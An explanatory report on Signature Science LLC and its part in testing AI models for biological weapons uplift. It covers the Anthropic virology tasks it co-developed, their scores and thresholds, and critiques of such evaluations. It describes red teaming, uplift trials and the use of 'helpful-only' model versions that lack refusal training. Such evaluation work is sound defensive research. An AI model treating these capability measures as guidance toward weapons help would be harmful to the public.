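# Signature Science LLC and the testing of AI models for biological weapons risk

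## The company and how it came to test AI models

Signature Science, LLC is a scientific contractor based in Austin, Texas. It does chemistry, biology, forensic and data work for government agencies and commercial clients, much of it on detecting chemical and biological threats. Since 2023 it has also tested artificial intelligence models to find out whether they could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses two virology tests for this purpose and names Signature Science as a co-developer of both.

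The worry applies above all to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. When a developer releases one, it usually publishes a system card, a report on the model's tests, results and safeguards. A model that can explain to a graduate student how to grow a virus can also explain it to someone who wants to cause harm. Developers and governments therefore want to measure uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with a model than with other tools such as internet search. A model gives no uplift when it repeats information that anyone could quickly find in a textbook, even if the answer looks alarming.

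Testers often start with red teaming, in which experts pose as malicious users to find out what harmful help the model gives. This is fairly quick, but it relies on the experts' judgement of how useful that help would be. An uplift study replaces that judgement with an experiment, in which researchers compare how well one group does a task with the model and another does it without. Both methods require people who know how the work is done in a laboratory and where beginners go wrong. Signature Science sells that knowledge, which it built up over two decades of government contracts.

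### Origins and ownership

According to Signature Science's *About Us* page, the company's founders came from Radian Corporation's Special Environmental Services unit, which had brought together national experts in "measurement and signatures intelligence" since 1991. This branch of intelligence identifies an activity by the physical traces it leaves, such as chemicals in the air downwind of a factory, and presumably gave the company its name. According to JustJobs' *Signature Science, LLC*, a company profile on a job board, employees organised a buyout of the unit from URS Corporation in March 2001. The profile is undated and no firmer source for the buyout has turned up, so the buyout is less well supported than the Radian connection.

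Signature Science has been a subsidiary of Southwest Research Institute (SwRI) from the start. SwRI is an independent non-profit with more than 2,500 employees that does applied research for government and industry. Signature Science (2022) called the company a "wholly owned subsidiary" when it announced its third president, Brian Schimmoller. SwRI's president, Adam Hamilton, was the founding president of Signature Science and now chairs the nine-member Managers Committee that governs it. Signature Science's *Leadership* page shows that four other members are current or former SwRI executives. They include the institute's chief operating officer, Ben Thacker, whose appointment Signature Science (2026) announced in February. Schimmoller also has a seat, and the remaining three members had their careers at a Texas health foundation, a power utility and a telephone company.

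The firm is small. Its entry in the directory of MTEC, a US medical technology consortium, lists between 51 and 250 employees, and the undated job-board profile gives nearly 90, of whom 13 had doctorates. The company nonetheless registers as a "Large Business", probably because federal size rules also count the parent's staff. Besides Austin, it has a site in Charlottesville, Virginia, where it also does AI work, and the company lists another facility in Arlington, near Washington.

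### The government work behind the expertise

The project most directly relevant to biological weapons was part of Fun GCAT (Functional Genomic and Computational Assessment of Threats), a programme run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. The programme studied how to tell whether a stretch of DNA is dangerous. According to IARPA's *Fun GCAT* page, screening software has traditionally looked sequences up in a table of known threats. That approach ignores what the DNA does, fails on sequences that are short or heavily engineered, and often requires an expert to check the results by hand. For example, if someone moves one harmful gene from a notorious bacterium into a harmless one, most of the resulting DNA matches a harmless organism, and the harmful gene is a small fragment in an unexpected place. IARPA wanted software that would judge such a fragment by its function.

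Signature Science led a team that won a $2.9 million contract under the programme in September 2017. Intelligence Community News reported a second phase of funding in April 2019 and a third in April 2020. IARPA was still paying for work under Fun GCAT in February 2022, when the company announced a joint project with Rice University on SeqScreen-Nano, a version of its software.

SeqScreen is a program that reads genetic sequences and estimates what they do. It compares each piece of DNA or protein in a sample with databases of sequences whose function is already known. Machine-learning models then attach labels to each piece, including one for whether it might help a microbe cause disease. The user gets a report that marks the sequences of concern. The program is open source, so anyone can inspect it or run it. The Nano version runs on a laptop and handles the long stretches of DNA that a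 pocket-sized sequencing device produces. Signature Science's *Press Releases* page describes the intended users as people in remote places with limited resources, who would learn more than an organism's name.

Other contracts involved wet laboratory work. In 2021 IARPA extended its support for a laboratory model of how pandemic viruses evolve. The company's scientists had engineered non-replicating SARS-CoV-2 vectors for this model. The Defense Department gave the company a contract in February 2019 under its Multi-Phase Chemical Agent Detector programme. In 2021 the US Navy paid the company about $293,000 for a year's work on a single-use test for first responders to detect fentanyl and similar drugs.

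This is a reasonable background for judging whether a chatbot's advice on growing a virus would work. According to MTEC's directory entry, the company also tests and benchmarks other people's sequence-screening tools and builds custom datasets for evaluating them. That work may be even closer to AI testing, because writing a hard, fair test for biosecurity software involves many of the same problems as writing one for a language model. An uplift study, however, is an experiment on people. It needs recruitment, a control group and statistics on human performance, which none of the projects above required.

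### What it offers AI developers

Signature Science (2025) dates the launch of its AI services to 2023. The company's *AI Safety & Performance Consultation Services* page now lists five services, led by Alan Smith for chemistry and Danielle LeSassier for biosafety. The account below is the company's own. The page names no client and reports no results, and the only independent descriptions of the services seem to be what developers have published about particular tests.

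In its red teaming, the company's threat experts act out scenarios as malicious actors. They look for information that is hard to get elsewhere and could help someone harm people, livestock or crops, and they check whether it is correct. They then report where the model's safeguards fail. The company says its experts also seek to correct scientifically flawed information. This seems to conflict with the aim of preventing harm, because a model that gives a malicious user wrong instructions is safer, in that respect, than one that gives correct instructions. The corrections presumably concern harmless science, but the company does not explain how it decides which information is safe to correct.

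The second service is writing multiple-choice or open-ended questions, with reference answers, across branches of chemistry and biology. Developers can use these to measure a model's knowledge and compare its score with those of human experts or other models. The company also offers such questions as training material, to make a model's answers more accurate and to prevent dangerous misuse. Using the same questions for both training and testing would make the test unreliable, because a model may reproduce answers it was trained on.

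The company's third service is writing rubrics for open-ended questions. A rubric lists what an answer must contain to earn credit. Scientific questions often have several correct answers, and a developer that wants to ask a model thousands of them needs a computer to grade the answers. Signature Science therefore revises each question until an automated grader can apply its rubric consistently. The rubric determines which answers count as correct, so a model can look more capable than it is if the rubric is too loose, or less capable if it is too strict.

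The fourth service, the human uplift study, takes place in a laboratory. Participants carry out practical chemical or biological tasks under controlled conditions, and the study measures whether, and by how much, a model helps a novice do the work of an expert. This measures practical ability more directly than any written test, because many people who could pass an exam on cell culture would still contaminate the cells. Uplift studies are also hard to do well. Signature Science (2026) reported that LeSassier was interviewed for a study, led by the research organisation RAND, of how people run them. The 16 practitioners interviewed described a recurring difficulty in applying controlled trial methods, which normally require the thing being tested to stay the same. AI models change quickly, what people can do without them also changes, and participants differ in how well they use them. The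 RAND-led team interviewed only people who had experience of conducting uplift studies, so LeSassier has presumably helped conduct at least one. Signature Science does not appear to have published the results of any under its own name.

In AI EmpiriTest, which appears to be the newest item on the list, the model designs the experiment and the company's scientists carry it out, the reverse of the uplift study. A client's AI tool produces a protocol for a molecular design task. The scientists order the reagents it calls for, including custom DNA, proteins or components of the gene-editing system CRISPR, and follow the protocol in the lab to test whether the design works. A protocol can look sound on paper but fail in the lab, and a grader who sees only the text may miss the problem.

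The company also says that EmpiriTest screens the tool for biosafety risks and shows how far the tool enables "a novice biologist" to do high-risk synthetic biology. The claim about novices is harder to accept as it stands, because expert scientists do the lab work. If a protocol omits that an enzyme should stay cold, they know to keep it cold and may do so without noticing the omission. Their success with a protocol therefore doesn't show that a novice would succeed, although if they fail, a novice probably would too. To find out what a novice could do, the company would need either to have novices do the lab work or to require its scientists to do exactly what the text tells them and nothing more. Its description mentions neither, and no EmpiriTest results appear to be public, so readers can't check how the company handles this in practice.

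### The agreement with the US government

In October 2025 Signature Science announced that it would offer the same services to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that tests AI models for national security risks. CAISI is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to NIST's page of the same name. It still covers biosecurity and chemical weapons, and one of its teams builds and runs chemical and biological evaluations. NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* page describes developers' part in testing before release as voluntary.

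The announcement concerned a "basic ordering agreement" with a ceiling of $3 million. FAR's *16.703 Basic ordering agreements*, a section of the federal rulebook on purchasing, states that such an agreement "is not a contract." It is a written understanding about future contracts, in which the agency and the company settle the terms, describe the kind of work as specifically as they can, and agree how to price it. The agency commits money only when it issues an order under those terms. The ceiling limits how much NIST may order but does not require it to order anything.

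Signature Science was one of five recipients named in NIST's award notice, *Develop Evaluations and Benchmarks for Assessing Chemical and Biological Capabilities* (2025), which is dated two months before the company's announcement. The others are Battelle Memorial Institute, Deloitte Consulting, Frontier Design Group and SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit. Deloitte and SecureBio worked with Signature Science on the virology tests for Anthropic, so all three have worked for a developer and also hold agreements with the government body that evaluates developers' models. The notice gives a total ceiling of $3 million but doesn't make clear whether the five share it. If they do, an equal split would be $600,000 each over up to five years. NIST had said in its solicitation that it would call for work "on an as needed basis".

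NIST has ordered some work. The *Commerce Award* page on Federal Compass, a commercial service that tracks federal contracts, shows an order to SecureBio for about $332,000, effective on October 17, 2025, four days before Signature Science issued its press release. The page also lists the full $3 million under SecureBio's agreement alone, which suggests separate ceilings, though the tracker may only be repeating the figure in the notice. No order to Signature Science has come to light, but one may exist, since an agency can place an order without either side announcing it. The agreement's first year ended on August 17, 2026, and it is unclear whether NIST has used the first of its four options to extend it.

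## The virology tests it helped Anthropic build, and their results

Anthropic calls the two tests that Signature Science helped develop "long-form virology tasks". They first appeared in May 2025, in Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, which lists SecureBio, Deloitte and Signature Science as partners in developing the tests. Anthropic was still using both in July 2026, when it released Claude Opus 5.

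### What a model has to do

In each test, a model plans how someone would obtain a dangerous virus, from start to finish. The tests cover two "agents", presumably pathogens, which Anthropic does not name. The tests for both have a design part, in which the model works out the molecular sequences and the workflow, and a laboratory part, in which it writes protocols for a person to follow. The model works by itself through many steps and can use search and bioinformatics software. The tests are automated, and nothing in Anthropic's description suggests that anyone tries the protocols in a laboratory.

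Anthropic chose long tasks because a short question only shows whether a model knows a fact. Acquiring a biological weapon takes many steps that can go wrong, and a few are bottlenecks where most attempts would fail. Because an error at one step could ruin the whole plan, Anthropic counts a test as a success only if the model completes every subtask accurately.

Going by the credits, Signature Science was not involved from the beginning. The *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card*, which covers the model before Claude 4, describes a single virology task with 13 subtasks and credits only SecureBio and Deloitte. Anthropic first credited Signature Science when it added a second task. This suggests that the company helped build the second task, but it may have helped revise the first one instead. Anthropic credits all three partners with both tests and does not specify what each one did.

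### The thresholds

In 2025 Anthropic's policy set a model's safeguards according to its capabilities. AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) was for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The policy measured that help against what such people could do with the tools available in 2023. ASL-3 models get stronger protection against misuse and tighter security than models at ASL-2, the level below.

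A score below 50% on the virology tasks helped rule out ASL-3, and a score above 80% helped rule it in. Scores in between required more testing.

The lower threshold is easier to defend. If a model with good tools and several attempts can't get halfway through a plan on a computer, it probably can't guide a beginner through carrying one out. A high score is weaker evidence that it can, because the beginner would still have to do the physical work. Anthropic notes that tests meant to show that a model has crossed a threshold typically involve trials with human participants. The virology tasks involve none, which may be why a score above 80% has never been enough by itself to decide the question.

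By 2026 Anthropic had changed its terminology. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 uses two capability thresholds, CB-1 and CB-2. A model has CB-1 capabilities if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain, and then deploy, known chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. This is close to the old ASL-3 definition without the radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic still uses "ASL-3" as the name for the protections it applies to models with CB-1 capabilities.

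CB-2 concerns novel weapons. A model reaches it if a well-funded team could use it in place of one of the few world-leading specialists whose scarcity is now the main barrier to developing such weapons. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, a blog post on an earlier 2026 model, objects that this wording makes the threshold strictly harder to reach. He argues that lacking a top virologist is only one of many barriers, and that a model could lower the others without reaching CB-2. He also notes that Anthropic called the change a revision in its policy but a clarification in its system card. The dispute does not directly affect the virology tasks, which Anthropic uses as evidence on CB-1. Anthropic now treats a score above 0.80 on these tasks as a sign of "notable capability", a milder label than the "rule-in" of 2025.

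### How to read a score

For its 2025 models, Anthropic reported the first task as a "max of 5" and the second as a "pass@5", but did not define either term alongside the scores. In AI testing, a max of 5 is normally the best score among five attempts, and a pass@5 is normally the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds.

Allowing five attempts can raise a score considerably. A hypothetical model that solves a task in 30% of independent attempts would fail all five about 17% of the time (0.7⁵), so it would solve the task at least once about 83% of the time. By the same arithmetic, a pass@5 of 0.72 would require a success rate of only about 22% per attempt. The real test has several subtasks and its score may be an average over them, so this calculation doesn't show Claude's true success rate.

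Claude Opus 4's score of 0.83 on the first task is the best of five runs, and it matches the 83% above only by coincidence. If each run could only pass or fail, the best of five would be either 0 or 1, so 0.83 implies partial credit. Anthropic writes that it grades end-to-end tasks by how close the result came to a working solution. The score is therefore not an 83% chance of obtaining a virus, and it may describe a plan that was mostly right but would still have failed.

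Scoring a model on its best attempt is generous, and Anthropic argued against it in a different test. On a set of "creative biology" questions, Claude Opus 4 averaged 0.45, but scored 0.81 when Anthropic took the best of 30 attempts at each question. Anthropic preferred the average because a malicious user could not tell which answers were correct. A beginner with five plans for obtaining a virus would have much the same problem. Still, the best-attempt score is a sensible choice for ruling out danger, because if a model's best attempt falls short, its average does too.

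Refusals can instead make scores too low, because a model loses credit for any part of a task it declines to do, whatever it knows. Anthropic therefore also tests "helpful-only" versions, which lack the training that makes a model refuse. When Claude Sonnet 4 refused part of the second task, Anthropic used a helpful-only version for that part. It did not do this for Claude Opus 4.1, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 attributes Opus 4.1's lower result to this difference.

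### The scores so far

The table below gives the scores by model. The score for Claude Mythos Preview comes from *Section 2*, a page of outside notes on that model's system card. For the newest models, Anthropic (2026) gives its conclusions about weapons risk but no virology scores in its Transparency Hub, a website that briefly summarizes each system card.

| Model | Date | Task 1 | Task 2 | Notes |
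|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | 0.55 | 0.635 | Released under ASL-2 |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 0.83 | 0.720 | ASL-3 as a precaution |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | 0.85 | – | Task 2 run without a helpful-only version |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 0.89 | 0.88 | ASL-3 as a precaution |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 2026 | – | – | Above 0.80, according to *Section 2* |
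| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 0.802 | 0.872 | Treated as CB-1, not CB-2 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | – | – | Treated as CB-1, not CB-2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 | September 2026 | – | – | Treated as CB-1, not CB-2 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | October 2026 | – | – | Treated as CB-1, not CB-2 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet is missing because its score is not comparable. Anthropic first reported that it scored 69.7% on the original single task, but wrote in the next card that Claude Sonnet 4 did slightly better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with scores of only 0.55 and 0.635. Both statements can be true only if the task or the scoring changed in between. Claude Opus 4's score on the second task is 0.720 in its own card but 0.75 in the card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a smaller discrepancy that Anthropic does not explain. Both figures fall between the two thresholds, so the discrepancy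 changes no conclusion.

Anthropic says scores improved from Claude 3.7 Sonnet through Sonnet 4 to Opus 4 mainly because the models got better at designing sequences. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then did slightly better on the laboratory protocols in the first task, and better on both parts of the second. The distinction between the two parts matters because the laboratory protocols are closer to what a beginner would need at the bench.

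Scores stop rising after September 2025. Claude Opus 5 came out ten months after Claude Sonnet 4.5 but scored lower on both tasks, and it passed the 0.80 mark on the first by only 0.002. This is weak evidence that Opus 5 is worse at virology. Anthropic calls Opus 5's results "end-to-end scores", without the labels "max of 5" or "pass@5", so the method may differ. Opus 5 also scored 0.59 on a separate test of virology questions with images, where the earlier Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.47 and human experts average 0.221. It is more likely that the long-form tasks no longer separate the strongest models well. The outside notes on Mythos Preview support this explanation, since that model only narrowly beat Claude Opus 4.6 and the models compared ranged from 0.79 to 1.00.

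### How the scores entered Anthropic's decisions

Claude Opus 4 is the only model in the table for which the tests may have affected Anthropic's choice of safeguards. It scored above the 80% threshold on one task and between the thresholds on the other. Anthropic wrote that this performance "increases our level of concern". It concluded that it could no longer rule out that the model had reached the capability that requires ASL-3 safeguards, and applied them as a precaution.

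Anthropic also considered several other results in that decision. In an uplift trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only basic internet resources scored 25% on average, and those who also had Claude Opus 4 scored 63%, an uplift of 2.53 times. Anthropic had set 2.8 times as the highest acceptable uplift and five times as the level that would create significant additional risk. The result was below the lower limit, but close enough that Anthropic was unwilling to rule out ASL-3. Every participant's plan still contained at least one critical failure. Deloitte's experts questioned the model over three days and saw substantially increased risk in parts of the process, along with errors that would have stopped many people from succeeding.

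Some of the evidence was more reassuring. Claude Opus 4 beat experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, well below Anthropic's threshold of 27. In another test, no model designed DNA that would both assemble into a virus and get past DNA suppliers' screening.

Both of Claude Sonnet 4's virology scores fell in the middle zone, so Anthropic needed other evidence. Its uplift in the trial was 1.70-fold, although Anthropic used an early version that was probably less capable. Deloitte judged the model similar to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and clearly below Claude Opus 4. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 under ASL-2.

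Anthropic dropped human testing for Claude Sonnet 4.5, running no uplift trial and no expert red teaming. It compared the model's automated results with those of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, which already had ASL-3 safeguards. Both virology scores were now above the old rule-in threshold. Anthropic still said that it had not determined whether the model definitively needed ASL-3 safeguards, but this made little practical difference because it applied them anyway.

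For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic again relied on automated tests alone to assess chemical and biological risk, because it judged the model no more capable in this area than Claude Mythos 5, an earlier and stronger model. It treated Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities mainly because the model was broadly more capable than others it already treated that way. The virology scores were consistent with that conclusion but hardly needed for it.

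These tests mattered even less to the finding that Opus 5 falls short of CB-2. For that question, Anthropic had other automated tests, built with the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics, in which models design RNA and predict whether altered virus shells will assemble. Opus 5 did about as well as Mythos 5 on these, so Anthropic turned to a small experiment in which a model ran a 24-hour, $10,000 protein-design project by itself. Mythos 5 delivered all 30 required designs. One of Opus 5's two runs produced 17 unranked designs, and the other produced none because the model got stuck checking its own work.

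Human testing continued for some of the strongest models. According to Anthropic, expert red teamers found that Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 had trouble producing new ideas and made scientific errors, which contributed to its judgment that both were below CB-2. For Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, Anthropic again used only automated tests. It says Sonnet 5.5 scored close to Opus 5.5 on three automated tests related to CB-1. These probably include the virology tasks, because those were one of the three kinds of automated CB-1 test Anthropic used for Opus 5.

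### Who did what

In the biology sections of the cards for Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 5, Anthropic credits Signature Science only with co-developing the long-form virology tasks. According to *SecureBio*, another page of the outside notes, the company has the same credit in the Mythos Preview card. None of these cards' biology sections attributes a finding, score or opinion about a Claude model to Signature Science.

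Deloitte's role was much larger. For Claude Opus 4, its staff did the ASL-3 red teaming, graded the plans in the uplift trial and wrote the 33 questions about biological weapons. In the later card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic also credits Deloitte with designing a harder trial, in which experts with PhDs worked out how to reconstruct a challenging virus. Those with the model scored 1.97 times as high as those with only the internet, just under the twofold difference Anthropic had chosen in advance as an important signal.

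SecureBio supplied the virology questions with images, the DNA screening test and the creative biology questions. The British company Faculty built computational biology tests, and two recruitment firms, SepalAI and Mercor, provided participants for the Opus 4 uplift trial. Claude Opus 4.5 also underwent a week of red teaming with the government centre CAISI. Anthropic did not name Signature Science in connection with chemical weapons, although they are one of the company's specialities. For Claude Opus 4, it instead cited analysis by the British and American government AI institutes.

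There is also no sign that Signature Science ran the virology tasks on Claude models or decided which scores counted as dangerous. Anthropic describes running the tests itself. It says that outside partners helped set the thresholds for the computational biology tests but doesn't say this about the virology tasks, so it may have set the 50% and 80% thresholds alone. Anthropic alone drew the conclusions from the results. For Claude Opus 4, one internal team wrote a report on the model's capabilities and another criticised it. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer and its chief executive then chose the level of safeguards.

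In the Opus 4 card, Anthropic reports that several external red-teaming partners found the model "qualitatively different" from anything they had tested before, but it does not name them in that passage. Signature Science sells red teaming, so it could have been one of them. However, Deloitte is the only company that the card's biology section names as a red teamer, and helping to develop a test is not evidence that Signature Science also red-teamed the model.

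Since Signature Science names no clients, it remains an open question whether OpenAI, Google, Meta, Amazon or xAI has hired it too.

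## What those test scores can and cannot show about weapons risk

A model that scores 0.85 on an automated virology test has produced good plans on a computer. To conclude that it makes a biological attack more likely, one has to assume that the test resembles the real work, and that a beginner could get equally good help from the model and notice when it is wrong. The beginner would then have to succeed in the lab, where cells die and samples get contaminated. Someone who can grow a virus would still have to turn it into a weapon and release it.

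There is less evidence for each of these steps than for the one before. Researchers have many tests of what models know, a few laboratory experiments with beginners, and no direct evidence on the last steps.

### What a high score measures

Shortly after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the research group Epoch AI published *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025), a review of eight AI developers' biological tests. The most common type of test was a set of questions that a computer can mark. These sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological tests, half of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. In early 2023, models mostly scored below human experts on the published sets. Two years later, they scored clearly above the experts on most of them, and many sets were saturated, meaning that scores were so close to the maximum that the test could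 barely separate good models from better ones.

Saturation doesn't show that models are dangerous. Ho and Berg argue that although a poor score is reassuring, a good one is ambiguous because question sets leave out so much of the real work. One set, for example, asks models to find errors that the test-writers planted in published laboratory protocols, but an attacker could look up the correct protocol.

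The long-form virology tasks that Signature Science helped develop avoid some of this, because a model can't just pick an answer from a list. A high score on them is better evidence than a high quiz score that the model can do the computer work, but it is no evidence about the person who would have to follow the protocols.

Outsiders also can't inspect the tasks. Ho and Berg complained that developers describe most of their unpublished tests so briefly that readers have to take the results on trust. Their example was the threshold for "significant additional risk" in the Claude Opus 4 uplift trial, which was five times the internet-only group's score of 25%, or 125%. Either scores could exceed 100% or no model could ever have reached the threshold, and the system card did not specify which. Some secrecy is sensible because a detailed marking scheme for acquiring a virus would help people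 who want to misuse one, but disclosing the range of possible scores would pose little risk.

Ho and Berg nevertheless thought Anthropic was "largely justified" in applying its ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4. They did not think the tests were strong evidence that amateurs could now build biological weapons, but Anthropic had claimed only that it could no longer rule this out. The tests covered a decent part of the process and gave no grounds for dismissing the danger.

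Saturation is still a problem. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, applied item response theory, a method from exam design that estimates how hard each question is and how well it separates strong candidates from weak ones. They found that many tasks no longer give useful information about models. Recent gains were concentrated in the difficult tasks, which researchers also think matter most for real-world risk. Flat scores on an old test, such as the long-form virology tasks, are therefore poor evidence that models have stopped improving.

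### The trial with 153 novices

The largest public experiment on novices in a laboratory took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025 and is reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The research organisation Active Site ran the trial, which recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. There is no sign that Signature Science took part.

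The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet with AI tools blocked, and 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. These models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology answers. Everyone worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions. They received a goal for each task, an equipped laboratory and a stock list that included unneeded reagents, but no protocols.

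The tasks imitated reverse genetics, in which a scientist makes a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus here was a harmless stand-in that made cells glow green. The main result depended on three of the five tasks: keeping human cells alive through repeated transfers, assembling two rings of DNA from fragments, and getting cells to produce the virus.

Four of the 77 people with models completed all three tasks (5.2%), against five of the 76 without (6.6%). One more success in the first group would have made the rates almost equal, and two more would have given it the higher rate. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* explains that the chances of passing each task multiply, so few people pass all three and one or two lucky participants can change the result.

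The researchers had planned for much higher success rates, 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the rates they saw, if models had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it.

Hong and colleagues then pooled all five tasks in a statistical model to get a more sensitive estimate. They estimated that people with AI were about 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 (about a quarter less likely) to 2.62. Because that range includes both no effect and a doubling, the trial neither shows uplift nor rules it out. It does make a very large effect, such as a fivefold one, unlikely for those models on those tasks. The researchers chose this analysis after low completion rates had undermined the planned one, so it deserves somewhat less weight.

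Other results suggested that the models helped modestly. The group with models was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of that group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, and they succeeded about six days sooner. But their confidence in the models fell over the weeks, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

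None of this can be carried over to the models of 2026. Participants began with Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5. GPT-5 arrived about two weeks before the trial ended, and Claude Opus 4.1 only four days before. In the group with AI, 40% never uploaded a photograph of their work to ask what was wrong, and users may since have learned to do so. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. But the trial was easier than real life in some respects, because the organisers supplied the laboratory and materials and simplified the DNA assembly.

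### Bad advice or unskilled hands

One explanation for why so few people succeeded is that they lacked tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to put into words. If so, better chatbots might not help much. The other explanation is that the models gave bad advice, which developers tend to fix.

SecureBio and RAND looked for the answer in the participants' chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) concentrated on the DNA assembly task, where participants first had to choose the right pieces from a bank of 17 fragments, a step done entirely on a computer. By the trial's original count, 56 people in the AI group requested the right fragments but only 12 went on to make the right DNA, which made clumsy lab work look like the main obstacle.

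But many of the 56 had requested both right and wrong fragments, then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues checked what people used in their last attempt and found that only 29 had used both the right fragments and a method that could work. Twelve successes out of 29 is 41%, about twice the rate the original count implied. The true rate for everyone might be lower, since those who chose correctly may also have been more careful workers. Still, the finding fits the trial's own results. DNA assembly was the only one of the five tasks in which the group with models had the lower success rate, and Hong and colleagues had noticed that models often produced incorrect sequences.

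This raises a question about the virology scores, because Claude Opus 4 was among the models in the trial and better sequence design had helped to raise its scores. Participants could switch between models, so the bad advice can't be attributed to Opus 4 in particular. The two results are also compatible. In Anthropic's test the model had bioinformatics software, a well-written task and five attempts, while in the trial it was working with a novice who might leave out the one detail that mattered. A test score can accurately measure what a model can do without predicting how much it will help a beginner.

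Rodriguez and colleagues say that 2026 models no longer make these mistakes and handle poorly written questions much better. They expect that a new trial could find more uplift. That seems plausible, but better advice on one computer step does not show how many novices would finish the whole sequence.

Other SecureBio staff go further and argue that inexperience was never much of a safeguard. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) separate routine skills from expert judgement. They estimate that learning to pipette or keep samples sterile takes days with supervision and weeks without it, while learning to diagnose a failure that no manual covers takes years. They argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only the routine skills. Part of their evidence is that many students learn laboratory work, but most students have teachers, and a lone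 attacker presumably would not.

The experiments partly support them. More than half of the internet-only group in the 2025 trial managed the cell culture task, which the researchers had expected to be much harder. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a 2024 pilot in which all participants did surprisingly well at basic laboratory protocols, with or without Claude. The pilot had only eight participants and found no uplift. But about 94% of the novices in the larger trial failed to complete the core sequence in eight weeks, even with the materials provided.

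### Expert judgement of the strongest models

A test of how to obtain a known virus provides little evidence about whether a model meets CB-2, Anthropic's threshold for help with novel weapons. In June 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. In September it reached the same conclusion about Claude Mythos 5.1, "with some uncertainty".

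Outside reviewers who read the published evidence on Mythos 5.1 agreed that the model probably had not crossed the threshold, but they were less satisfied with how Anthropic had reached that conclusion. Anthropic relied mostly on the opinions of human experts. The reviewers thought there might have been fewer than ten of them, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. With so few people, one unusually strict or lenient expert could change the overall assessment. Expert sessions also take time, and developers have less of it as they release models faster.

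The reviewers wanted more experts and new automated tests, and they criticized an existing test of RNA design. Human participants could spend two to three hours on it, while the model had two hours of tool use and an allowance of one million tokens, the small units of text that models process. The reviewers estimated that the humans had two to ten times the model's resources, but comparing a scientist's wages with the price of tokens is a rough way to judge fairness. They also suggested that Anthropic raise the token allowance and publish how the score changes, which would be more informative than the estimate. If the score rises, the original test understated what the model can do.

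They also objected that Anthropic had disclosed no outside check of its chemical and biological findings, although it had given third parties access to a near-final version of the model to assess other risks. Anthropic does not appear to have replied publicly.

### Testing without making a weapon

More experts and better tests would still not directly test whether a model helps someone build a biological weapon. Steph Guerra leads RAND's work on AI and biology and, according to RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026), previously built up the US government's capacity to evaluate AI models at NIST. She told the Financial Times, in a report carried by The Irish Times as *Artificial intelligence*, that "you can't test someone actually building a bioweapon". A study in which novices tried to make a dangerous influenza virus would create the hazard it was meant to measure. Guerra said in an interview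 with RAND that researchers therefore rely on "snapshots" of separate parts of the process.

Bench studies with harmless stand-ins are the most realistic tests available. They can show where novices get stuck and whether a newer model gets them past that point. Researchers could also use them to check the automated tests, by giving groups of novices different models and seeing whether the models with higher virology scores helped people more. No such comparison seems to exist for the long-form virology tasks. Signature Science sells laboratory uplift studies, so it could in principle run one.

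In lessons published by METR (2026), a research group that measures AI capabilities, one of the trial's co-authors put its cost at $1.9 million, less than the estimated $2.9 million for one well-known set of biology questions. Time is a bigger obstacle than cost, since four new frontier models came out while the trial was running. He proposes a large trial about every six months, with automated tests for the models released in between. This would work only where a developer can tighten a model's safeguards after a worrying result, which it can't do once it has let people download the model.

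According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters thought that if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely. That is a judgement rather than a measurement, but it makes sense that risk would rise less than skill, because an attacker needs more than laboratory skill.

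## Independence and disclosure when developers hire their testers

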